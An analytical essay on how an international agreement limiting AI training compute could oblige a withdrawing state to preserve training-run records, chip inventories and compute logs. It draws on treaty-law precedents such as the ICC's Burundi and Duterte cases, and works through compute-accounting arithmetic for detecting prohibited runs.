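# Keeping AI training records and compute logs after a state leaves an AI agreement

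## Why evidence of past compliance is at risk when a state leaves

An international agreement to limit AI would restrict how its member states train AI models, most likely by capping the computation used in a single training run. Much of the work of checking that members keep to the cap would depend on records, namely files that document how a developer trained a model, lists of the specialized chips it owns, and logs of what those chips did. Most of these records are held inside the state being checked. When that state leaves the agreement, it keeps the records, and inspectors lose their right to see them unless the treaty provides otherwise. The state can then alter or delete the evidence of what it did as a member. The obvious remedy is a *retention duty*, an obligation to preserve specified records, unaltered and readable, for a set time. No known AI agreement contains a retention duty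 that continues after the state leaves.

### A suspected training run

In a hypothetical case, a state belongs to an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure the size of a run. The state has declared a data center with the computing capacity of 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips (2,000 H100-equivalents) and told the other members that the center only runs existing models for customers. One March it gives notice that it will withdraw, and the withdrawal takes effect the following March. A year after that, an engineer who has moved abroad tells a foreign government that the center spent part of its last year under the agreement training a new model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit.

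A run of that size could finish in roughly seventeen and a half days on 2,000 H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its own estimates on chips that compute in an 8-bit number format at half their peak speed. At that rate, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 2,000 perform about 2 × 10¹⁸. The dispute is therefore over a period of about two and a half weeks, one to two years in the past.

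With the records, the *verifier* (the state or international body that checks compliance) can compare the job schedule for the weeks in question with the center's power use and network traffic. Training by the methods of 2025 needs much more bandwidth between chips than serving a finished model does, so a training run logged as customer traffic should show more traffic between chips than serving would. The verifier can also check the chip register to see whether all 2,000 chips were in the building. If the state says it trained only a small, permitted model, the verifier can ask for the files of that run and repeat part of it. A state might falsify any one of these records, but it is harder to falsify all of them so that they still agree with each other.

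Without the records, the verifier has the engineer's account, satellite images, whatever the state handed over while it was a member, and perhaps some figures from an electricity company. The chips may still be in their racks, but their working memory empties when the power goes off, and examining them would reveal little about a job from two years earlier. A finished model, if inspectors found one, would not by itself prove when the state trained it.

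Losing these records also hurts a state that complied with the agreement. If an engineer who accuses it of a past violation is lying or mistaken, the logs are the state's best means of proving it. They may already be gone, because companies overwrite logs and delete old files to free storage, and nobody has a duty to stop them after the state leaves.

### The records and the calendar

Three kinds of record matter in the case. *Training-run records* document how a developer trained a model, and consist of the code, data, settings, checkpoints and compute totals. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one moment in the run. It often includes the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A *chip inventory* lists AI chips by type, serial number and location, and records their transfer and destruction. *Compute logs*,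 or usage logs, record what the chips did and when, including job schedules, power use and network traffic.

A *FLOP threshold* is the size of training run at which a rule begins to apply. Scher and colleagues propose three. Runs above 10²² FLOP must be reported and approved in advance, and runs above 10²⁴ are prohibited. Further training of any model that existed before the agreement has a lower ceiling, 10²³, because many of these models are already larger than the draft would allow and their weights are public. Nobody can recall public weights, but a treaty can forbid large modifications to the models. Scher and colleagues offer the three figures as best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

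The thresholds complicate reconstruction because a run's compute total does not always show whether the run was lawful. Suppose the departing state admits to a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run was lawful if the developer began from scratch and had approval, but five times over the limit if the developer began from a model that predated the agreement. The verifier needs the starting weights to tell which happened. Anyone judging an old run also needs to know which limit applied on the day and whether an exemption covered the run. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the governing council confirms it. The body can also authorize larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

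A *departing state* is one that has given notice of withdrawal or has already left. The *notice period* runs from the announcement to the *exit date*, the day withdrawal takes legal effect. In the invented case, the notice period lasts a year, during which all the state's existing duties continue. Those duties end on the exit date unless they are covered by a *survival clause*, a treaty provision that keeps a stated obligation binding after withdrawal. How far such a clause can bind a state that has left is a question for treaty law. A retention duty with a survival clause would run for a *retention period*, counted from a stated event such as the exit date or the end of the training run.

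### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement of this kind. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

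The November meetings added no verification terms to the public record. Before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a dialogue that would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 20, Bessent instead announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also refers to "other safeguards" but doesn't mention inspections, declarations or records. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and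 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The two leaders also disagree about regulation. At the Shenzhen talks, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

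None of the announced terms limits training, so neither state has any past compliance to document under them, and no evidence would be at risk if one left the dialogue. The retention problem arises only with an agreement that contains limits, and so far such agreements are only proposals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published four days after Bessent's announcement, examines how the two countries could turn broad governance goals into claims that can be checked. "No run above 10²⁴ FLOP took place before the exit date" would be a claim of that sort. The paper describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

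### Records in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote the fullest public draft of an agreement with limits. MIRI argues that superintelligent AI built by anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, and the draft is accordingly strict. Under it, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but their draft is specific enough to show which records a strict agreement would create and where each would be when a member left.

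| Record | What a member must do | Copy outside the state on the exit date? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP | Report them before the run and give CTB staff supervised access | Not assured; staff may review them on site, with protections against duplication |
| Checkpoints | Provide them when the CTB asks | Only those the CTB asked for |
| Register of chip clusters | File it within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days | Yes, as of the last update |
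| Chip transfers and destruction | Give 14 days' notice of transfers and submit destruction certificates | Yes |
| Workload declarations, power and network measurements | Accept the monitoring methods that the CTB chooses | Depends on the methods |
| Runs below 10²² FLOP | Nothing | No |

The verifier would keep the chip inventory whatever the departing state did, because it would already hold a dated series of registers. Each entry gives the chips' location, type, quantity, connections to one another and, where available, serial numbers. The register covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a size Scher and colleagues chose partly because 16 such chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the registers record where the chips were, not what they were used for, and a state could begin and finish the hypothetical run, which lasts seventeen and a half days, between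 two updates.

To check past compliance, the verifier needs logs and training files, for which the draft gives much weaker assurance. Article IV forbids inspectors to remove electronic storage devices or data from a training facility. This protects training data, which can include medical records, trade secrets and classified material, and states would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors without some such protection. But it also leaves the most informative evidence about a run with the party that has the most reason to destroy it. Checkpoints could in principle go to the CTB, but only if someone asked for them while the state was still a member, and nobody would know to ask for checkpoints of a run that the state had disguised as something else.

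Article X requires the CTB to pass everything that reaches it, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. If a third state left, both governments would still have copies, and if one of the two left, the other would keep its own. This is a fairly good safeguard against losing the shared archive, but it does not protect files that never reached the CTB.

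A state's exit also weakens inspection powers. While a state is a member, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the state must open within 24 hours. The council has to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself even during its notice period. After a state leaves, Article X still allows the council to request information from it, but a non-party has no duty to answer.

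Articles I to X create all these records but set no period for which a state or the CTB must keep them. Article XV requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice, cooperate with the coalition and remove its chips. These terms are meant to limit what the state might build next, as is Article VI, which lets the council limit annual chip production so that no member can stockpile chips and then develop superintelligence soon after withdrawing. That priority is understandable given the size of the danger, but it leaves evidence of past compliance unprotected. A data center's logs could easily be lost when its chips are removed, unless someone has copied the logs first.

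### Finke on exit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) addresses exit directly and assumes limits on training compute much like those in the MIRI draft. It recommends a fixed term. An organization founded at the start would specify the conditions under which AI development can safely resume, and in the meantime a member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed term creates a record problem that withdrawal clauses do not cover. If the agreement simply expired, every member's duties would end on the same day, and Finke expects that developers confident that it would not be renewed would spend the preceding months preparing to expand. Records from those months would be among the most worth keeping.

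Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's AI infrastructure, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. A violation damages a state's reputation only if others can establish that it happened, so on this assumption preserving evidence matters more than it would under an agreement with stronger enforcement.

Finke proposes four months' notice when a single state withdraws, a third of the period in the MIRI draft. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data center to house them. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and Finke argues that members should have at least that long to stay ahead. This is fairly short, as Finke notes, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

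The calculation is about the race with outsiders and leaves out the time a verifier would need to secure evidence. If members updated their chip registers every 90 days, as Scher and colleagues propose, a four-month notice period would allow time for one or two more updates before the exit date, and a twelve-month period would allow time for four or five.

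## Whether a state that has left can be bound to keep records

Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical case is right, and the data center did exceed the training limit during the state's last year as a member. Under the general law of treaties, the state remains responsible for that breach after it leaves, even if the drafters never thought about exit. But it probably has no duty to keep the logs that would prove the breach, or to show them to anyone, unless the drafters included that duty in the agreement.

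### Article 70 of the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) governs how states make, interpret and end other treaties. Article 70 sets out what happens when a treaty ends. Unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, termination "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty" (paragraph 1(a)), but it "does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation of the parties" that arose "through the execution of the treaty prior to its termination" (paragraph 1(b)). Paragraph 2 applies the same rules when a single state withdraws from a multilateral treaty, starting on the day its withdrawal takes effect. These quotations are from the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987).

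Responsibility for a breach committed before a state left falls under 1(b). The other members acquired a claim when the state exceeded the limit, and leaving later does not cancel that claim.

Keeping logs is different because storing files year after year looks like a continuing duty, and under 1(a) such duties end on the exit date. A 1990 arbitration between New Zealand and France dealt with a duty of the same kind. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, and France agreed the next year that two of them would spend three years on a Pacific atoll, but it took both home early. The arbitrators ruled after the three years had run out. They found France in breach but refused to order it to send the agents back, because its duty to keep them on the atoll had expired.

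A lawyer for the remaining members could argue instead that the departing state is still bound. If the agreement required developers to keep the files of every run for ten years, the obligation arose on the day of the run, and 1(b) preserves obligations that arose before exit. The departing state would answer that ten years of storage is the "further" performance from which 1(a) releases it. Both readings are defensible, and a verifier should not have to win this argument before it can see a log. Drafters can avoid the argument by using the opening exception to provide that the duty continues after exit.

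Another reason to write the rule into the agreement is that the Vienna Convention does not bind the United States as a treaty. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, although American governments have long accepted many of its provisions as customary law. China is a party. For an agreement led by these two states, an explicit clause is safer than having to argue over what customary law requires.

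### Treaties that continue to bind former members

Some treaties contain survival clauses. The most detailed is Article 127(2) of the *Rome Statute*, which founded the International Criminal Court. A state "shall not be discharged, by reason of its withdrawal" from obligations that arose while it was a party. Withdrawal also "shall not affect any cooperation with the Court" in investigations and proceedings that began before the withdrawal took effect, if the state had a duty to cooperate in them. Nor may it prejudice "the continued consideration of any matter which was already under consideration" by then. The cooperation clause comes closest to a duty to keep records, because cooperation under the Statute includes providing official records and helping to preserve evidence.

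Under Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, leaving the Convention does not release a state from its obligations "in respect of any act" before the exit date that may have violated the Convention. The same rule covers a state that ceases to belong to the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention. Article 58 concerns responsibility and does not mention evidence.

The EU-UK Withdrawal Agreement adds a time limit. Under Article 87, the European Commission may sue the United Kingdom in the EU's Court of Justice over breaches from before the transition period ended on December 31, 2020, but only "within 4 years after the end of the transition period". PubAffairs Bruxelles notes that Article 89 makes the resulting judgments binding on and in the United Kingdom.

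### The International Criminal Court and its former members

Judges have applied Article 127(2) to two states that left. Burundi gave notice in October 2016 and left a year later. In September 2017, the ICC's prosecutor asked under seal for permission to investigate. The judges granted it before the exit date and held that Burundi's duties under that decision would survive its withdrawal. According to Ochoa's *A Not So Clean Break* (2026), this obliges Burundi to cooperate for as long as the investigation and any later proceedings last. Ochoa also reports that murder, torture and forced disappearances have continued in Burundi with almost complete impunity, so the surviving duty has had little visible effect on the government.

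The Philippines was a harder case because the prosecutor had done less by the exit date. On February 8, 2018, she announced a preliminary examination, the stage at which prosecutors decide whether to seek a full investigation. The Philippines gave notice five weeks later and left on March 17, 2019. Judges authorized an investigation only in September 2021. Lawyers for former President Rodrigo Duterte, who faces charges over killings in a campaign against drugs, argued that the Court had acted too late.

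In its *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), the ICC Appeals Chamber rejected the argument. It distinguished the existence of jurisdiction, which ends when a state leaves, from the exercise of jurisdiction in a particular case. It accepted that a state must be a party when the Court exercises jurisdiction, since the right to withdraw would be ineffective if the Court could act against former members indefinitely. But Article 127(2) preserves matters already under consideration, and a majority counted the preliminary examination as one, because otherwise a state could escape by giving notice of withdrawal once it learned that the prosecutor was examining it. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze dissented on whether a preliminary examination qualifies.

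A clause that preserved only pending matters would not help an AI verifier in the hypothetical case, because nobody suspected the data center until a year after the exit date. The wording on obligations that arose during membership would help only if the agreement had already imposed a duty to keep records. The duty should therefore attach to each record when the developer or operator creates it, whether or not anyone has opened an inquiry.

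Duterte's trial opened on November 30, 2026 (Corder, 2026, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown*), more than seven and a half years after the exit date. It could open because the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and surrendered him. Counsel for the victims told the ICC that the surrender showed the country still considered itself bound, while the defense pointed out that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had often contested the Court's jurisdiction. Duterte's own government had given the notice of withdrawal, and his successor's government handed him over. Similarly, the government that leaves an AI agreement could ignore a duty to retain records, and a later government could find that duty useful if the files still exist.

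More states are leaving the Court. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* lists withdrawal notices from Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela and Chad in June and July 2026, each effective a year later. American pressure played some part. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, quotes Chad's foreign minister on a July 23 call in which a US official asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad gave notice four days later. In September, Nauru heeded President Trump's call to leave, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026). Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) reported Tajikistan's move to withdraw in November. Hungary, by contrast, cancelled its withdrawal in late May, days before it would have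 taken effect.

The five withdrawals in the database are all still in their notice periods, so it is too early to know whether these states will cooperate after they leave. Mali is under investigation, and Venezuela complained in its notice about a preliminary examination that the prosecutor opened in 2018, so Article 127(2) should preserve both matters. But Chad, Niger and Burkina Faso are not among the African countries that Chad's notice lists as under investigation or examination. Unless the prosecutor opens a matter in those three states before mid-2027, or the UN Security Council later refers one, the Court may be unable to try crimes committed there during membership.

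### Russia and the United Kingdom after exit

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on March 16, 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on September 16. The European Court of Human Rights has relied on Article 58 of the Convention to continue judging what Russia did up to that date. In *Svetova and Others v. Russia* (2023), it also held that a state that has left must still cooperate with the Court for as long as the Court can hear such cases. Article 58 does not mention cooperation, so the ruling is a useful precedent for arguing that a duty to produce evidence survives without an express clause.

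Russia has ignored the ruling. It stopped taking part in the proceedings, and in June 2022 it enacted a law under which it does not carry out Strasbourg judgments that became final after March 15 of that year. The Court continued without it, and in July 2025 the Grand Chamber found Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine and for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The judges could decide those cases because so much of the evidence was outside Russia, in reports by international bodies, witness statements and the files of the Dutch-led criminal investigation. A secret training run would leave much less evidence abroad.

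In February 2020 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court authorized enforcement of an arbitral award to investors, although the Commission considered payment of the award to be illegal state aid by Romania. The CJEU's *The United Kingdom has infringed EU law* (2024) announced that this authorization breached EU law. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024) was a default judgment, given because the United Kingdom filed no defense.

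On December 16, 2024, fifteen days before its four-year limit expired, the Commission referred two more cases. One concerned British investment treaties with six EU states. The Commission had set out its complaint in a formal opinion in October 2020, and the United Kingdom never replied, according to EU Reporter. The other concerned free-movement rights under British law as it stood when the transition ended, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU takes Britain to CJEU over citizens rights*.

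The Court could decide these cases without British archives because the evidence was public. It could read the Supreme Court judgment, the investment treaties and the legislation whether or not the British government responded. Drafters of an AI agreement can borrow the idea of a fixed period for bringing claims over past conduct, but they can't assume the evidence will last that long, because a developer's logs are private and easy to delete.

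### If the state ignores the clause

The obvious objection is that a state with something to hide will not keep incriminating records just because a treaty it has renounced requires it to. Russia's conduct makes this objection hard to dismiss. Finke argues that states are likely to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out, and that an agreement that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. A demanding exit clause might therefore deter some states from joining and encourage others to cheat.

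The clause would still change the legal position, because without it a state can wipe its servers the day after exit and break no rule. The clause would make deletion a new breach, which the other members could establish without proving what the files contained. If reputation is the main reason to comply, as Finke assumes, that has some value even against a state that no court can compel. The clause would also restrict sovereignty fairly little, since a former member could train whatever it liked and would only have to keep a finite set of old files. The state would probably object more to showing the files than to storing them, so drafters can make preservation automatic and access conditional on a reasoned request.

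Drafters can also put the duty to keep records in a separate protocol with its own exit terms. A state that left the main agreement would then remain a party to this short protocol. The EU-UK agreement works somewhat like this, since the duties in Article 87 come from a new treaty that the United Kingdom signed as it left. But both sides wanted an orderly departure, and a state that leaves an AI agreement in a hurry may want nothing from the remaining members. The records protocol should therefore be in force from the beginning, as nuclear safeguards agreements are while a state belongs to the treaty they serve. It would remove the excuse that the duty to keep records ended with the limits on training, though it would not stop a determined violator.

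Domestic law applies to the people who control the files. A draft of the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, included in HSF Kramer's *Draft Withdrawal Agreement Comparison*, required the United Kingdom to ensure compliance "through domestic primary legislation", meaning an act of Parliament, and the final text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019) kept the requirement. An AI agreement could oblige each member, when it joins, to pass a statute that requires developers and data-center operators to keep specified records and punishes managers who delete them. The statute would stay in force after the state left, until its legislature repealed it.

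Domestic courts may also support the duty. Ochoa notes that the Philippine Supreme Court affirmed in 2021 that the country still had to accept ICC jurisdiction over alleged crimes from its years of membership. But a state could repeal the domestic law behind the duty, and quickly. Russia changed its law on Strasbourg judgments less than three months after its expulsion. Legislatures usually act in public, though, so the other members would have at least some warning that the records were at risk.

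Copies already abroad on the exit date depend least on the departing state's goodwill, which is the main argument for foreign custody of the most important records. If a government has decided to destroy evidence, these copies will protect it better than any wording in the agreement. The legal duty is more useful when a state leaves for unrelated reasons, or when its companies would otherwise routinely delete old logs.

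### What a retention clause must state

| Element | What the clause should settle | The gap if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Which training-run records, chip inventories and compute logs the duty covers, from the moment of their creation | A violation that comes to light only after exit may fall outside the duty |
| Holder | Whether the state, the operator or an outside custodian keeps them, and who takes over if a company closes | The state and the company can each blame the other for a loss |
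| Starting event | The event that starts the retention period, and whose date is decisive | The parties can disagree about when the duty ends |
| Length | A fixed number of years, with an extension while a dispute is open | The state can wait out a slow case |
| Access | Who may ask, on what grounds, what they may see and how soon | The state can keep the files and show them to nobody |
| Dispute body | A court or panel with continuing power over former members, able to decide if one stays away | The claim survives, but nobody can hear it |
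| Immunity from withdrawal | That neither withdrawal nor expiry of the main agreement ends the clause | Article 70(1)(a) arguably releases the state on the exit date |

The event that starts the retention period needs careful definition, because the date of a state's exit can be unclear. In its notice of July 24, 2026, Venezuela declared that it was leaving the Rome Statute with immediate effect, but the Dutch Treaty Database lists the exit date as July 24, 2027, in line with the Statute's one-year rule. The same database lists Burundi's exit as November 27, 2017, a month later than the date the ICC uses. States can also dispute whether an exit was valid, as they have over North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement should name one office to set the date and should keep the retention duty in force while any such dispute continues.

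The treaty also needs to say explicitly that the duty to keep records survives withdrawal, because a state that withdraws from a treaty ordinarily withdraws from all of it. Leaving this unsaid is somewhat safer if the duty is in a separate protocol with no withdrawal clause. Finke quotes Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state can't withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on ending or leaving it, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A departing state would claim one of those exceptions. It might also invoke Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, but that article requires a change that radically transforms the duties still to be performed, and storing old files is much the same work whatever happens in AI. The safest wording would let the duty end only when the retention period runs out or all the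 parties, including the former member, agree to end it.

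## Which records to keep, and how chip and usage records add up

If a retention clause covers "all relevant records", the departing state will decide which ones are relevant. Drafters can avoid this by listing the questions a verifier will ask after the exit date, then naming the records needed to answer them. For an agreement with a training limit, four questions cover most of what a verifier will need to know.

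| Question | Records to keep | Check they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone carry out a training run above the threshold? | Job schedules, power readings for each server, traffic between servers, compute totals for each declared job | Compare the chip time available with the chip time that declared jobs needed, and see whether the remainder could hold a prohibited run |
| Did the state declare all its chips? | Chip registers with serial numbers, purchase and import records, chipmakers' sales records | Compare the chips that entered the state with the chips in the register |
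| Did chips leave the declared sites? | Transfer notices and approvals, receipts from the new site, destruction certificates, inspection reports, camera footage | Add up arrivals and departures, then look for selected serial numbers on site |
| Was a declared run what the developer claimed? | Code, data, settings, starting weights, checkpoints, software and hardware details | Repeat parts of the run and compare the results |

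*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the task in much the same way. It argues that verification is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to beat. A retention duty has the same weakness, since a state that must keep perfect job logs but no transfer records can move chips to a site that has no logs.

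### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all these checks without the others:

- security features inside AI chips, which could sign certificates of what the chips computed
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with repeat runs of declared work
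- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The location of each layer's evidence matters after a state leaves. Chips, taps and sensors generate records inside the data center, and only if someone installed or activated the equipment while the state was a member. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these technical layers until much more research is done. The verifier or other governments already hold the interview notes, whistleblower reports and intelligence files, so the departing state can't delete them. But these records are only as reliable as the witnesses, and a state could limit knowledge of a secret run to a few loyal people.

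A list of who worked at each site, and when, would take little effort to keep and would help a verifier who receives an allegation a year after exit find witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Baker and colleagues note that data-center builders, maintenance crews and suppliers' staff might also notice a violation. They also warn that there may be fewer witnesses as AI takes over engineering work, which is a reason not to rely on witnesses alone.

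### Matching chip time to permitted uses

The first row of the table relies on *compute accounting*. The verifier estimates how much computing a site did and subtracts the amount explained by declared, permitted work. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the site did not host one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same argument using chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A data center operator would keep a registry of what its chips did and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

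The difficulty is that an hour of chip time can contain very different amounts of work. *Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful computation, and Baker and colleagues put its range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. They offer three ways to deal with this. The simplest assumes that declared jobs ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

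Suppose an operator declares an approved run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP that occupied 10,000 H100s for five days, or 1.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50% utilization in training. At that rate, the run needed only about 449,000 chip-hours, which leaves about 751,000 unexplained. Even at 40% utilization, the unexplained chip-hours could support a second run of slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

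The operator may have an innocent explanation. If the declared run took all five days, utilization was about 19%, which is poor but possible for an inexperienced team with failing hardware. Logs of crashes, restarts and job performance would help show whether that happened. Without them, the verifier can't tell an inefficient developer from a dishonest one, and will make false accusations if it relies on a strict efficiency assumption.

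Another method estimates the number of operations from electricity use and compares it with the number the declared jobs required. The verifier has to allow for repeated work, since chips often recompute results during training instead of holding them in memory. Scher and colleagues count "operations done" in their draft but don't say explicitly whether that includes repeated operations. Negotiators should settle this, because otherwise the same logs could give two different totals.

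The remaining method uses physical signatures, the characteristic patterns of power use and network traffic that each type of job should produce. The verifier counts the chip-hours whose pattern fits a job it has already verified. All three methods require some way to check the declared jobs themselves, so compute accounting is incomplete without at least some training-run records.

Non-AI work needs an entry too, because AI chips can also run scientific simulations and an operator could report training as simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the claimed activity makes sense for the organization. An AI company that reported using $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, for example, would warrant a closer look. Idle time and maintenance also need entries, with power readings low enough to support them.

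### A prohibited run in 2.9 days

The MIRI draft's limit shows how detailed the logs have to be. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. A site with 10,000 of them, working at 40% utilization, performs

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

It reaches 10²⁴ in about 252,500 seconds, which is 2.9 days or 0.8% of a year. Under Scher and colleagues' more demanding assumptions of 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, it takes 1.2 days. The log should therefore also record the number format.

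A monthly summary would not expose such a run, because the operator could hide the chip-hours it used, about a tenth of the month's total, by reporting 70% customer work instead of 60%. Hourly records would be much harder to reconcile with that report, because they should show the whole site switching from customer work to something else for almost three days.

The operator could also run the job slowly. Eighty chips, or ten servers with eight chips each, would reach the limit in a year at 40% utilization. The other 9,920 chips could serve customers throughout, and hourly totals for the whole site would look normal. The logs need to cover short time intervals and record each server separately to catch both versions.

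Annual totals are nearly useless at this scale. If the operator accounted for 99% of the site's chip-hours over a year, the missing 1% would still be enough for a run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger runs, in which thousands of chips work for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months at 40% utilization would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues also regard sensors outside the chips as best suited to rules that can tolerate substantial error. An agreement that kept the MIRI draft's limit would need either much better measurement than they assume or strong evidence from other records.

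### Chip inventories

An inventory is useful as evidence because it has to balance. Suppose a site starts the year with 10,000 H100s, receives 600, transfers 400 elsewhere and destroys 120. It should finish with 10,080. If inspectors count 10,000, then 80 chips are missing, which is enough for the slow run.

Each term in that sum needs its own document. Serial numbers let a verifier follow individual chips, so that the operator cannot fill a gap with borrowed ones. Scher and colleagues would require advance notice of transfers and approval from the technical body, and inspectors could watch the move. A receipt from the destination completes the record. Their draft also treats a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and it bans the resale of parts without permission. Without these rules, an operator could write off chips as defective and repair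 them somewhere else.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 80 of 10,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of about 370 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart favor such checks, backed by cameras that would show anyone removing or swapping chips between visits. The sample works only if the operator can't copy a serial number onto another chip, so Baker and colleagues recommend identifiers that are hard to fake. The verifier should keep the list of serial numbers it picked and the results, because it may not be able to repeat the inspection after the state leaves.

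The records can still balance perfectly when the inventory is wrong, because chips that never entered the register don't affect the sum. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. The register also leaves out groups of 16 or fewer H100s, so a state could keep many such groups and connect them later.

Outside sources can test some of these gaps, depending on the size of the cluster:

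| Outside source | What it can test | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records of chipmakers and distributors | Whether the register includes the chips that the state's companies bought | Smuggled chips, and chips from a domestic maker that cooperates with the state |
| Records of other data-center suppliers | Whether someone bought cooling or power equipment for an undeclared site | Small clusters in ordinary buildings |
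| Satellite and thermal images | Whether a large undeclared site exists | Of limited use at 1,000 H100-equivalents and little or none at 100 |
| Electricity data | Whether a building uses far more power than its stated purpose requires | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden chips at a site of any size | Small, loyal teams |

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips in the 10,000-chip site use 7 megawatts at full power. The 80 missing chips would use 56 kilowatts, which could be mistaken for an ordinary business's load. To find a stock that small, the verifier has to rely on sales records and people. Sales records are especially useful when the seller is abroad, because the departing state has no control over them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting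 better at training one model across several distant sites.

### Compute logs

The *job schedule* is the easiest log to read and to falsify. It records which job ran on which chips, when, and for whom, but the operator labels the jobs, and someone can start a job without using the scheduling software. A verifier should therefore check its entries against other records.

Another way to test the records is to check them against payments. If the operator attributes the 2.9 days to paying customers, the roughly 700,000 chip-hours should have brought in about $1.4 million at $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The customers should have invoices and perhaps logs of their own. An operator can forge its own accounts, but it would need accomplices to forge its customers' accounts, and foreign customers' records are outside the state. This test is weaker when a company or government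 uses the chips for its own purposes, because there may be no payments to check.

*Power readings* don't depend on the job's label, but they are only a loose measure of computation. The energy a computation uses varies with the type of operation, the number format, the amount of data moving through memory and the chip's clock speed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of the run varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The prohibited run in the example is only 0.8% of a year's chip time, so an ordinary fluctuation could exceed it in an annual total. Power use for the whole building also includes cooling, so Baker and colleagues suggest separate meters for each server or chip if the verifier needs more precision. They add that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

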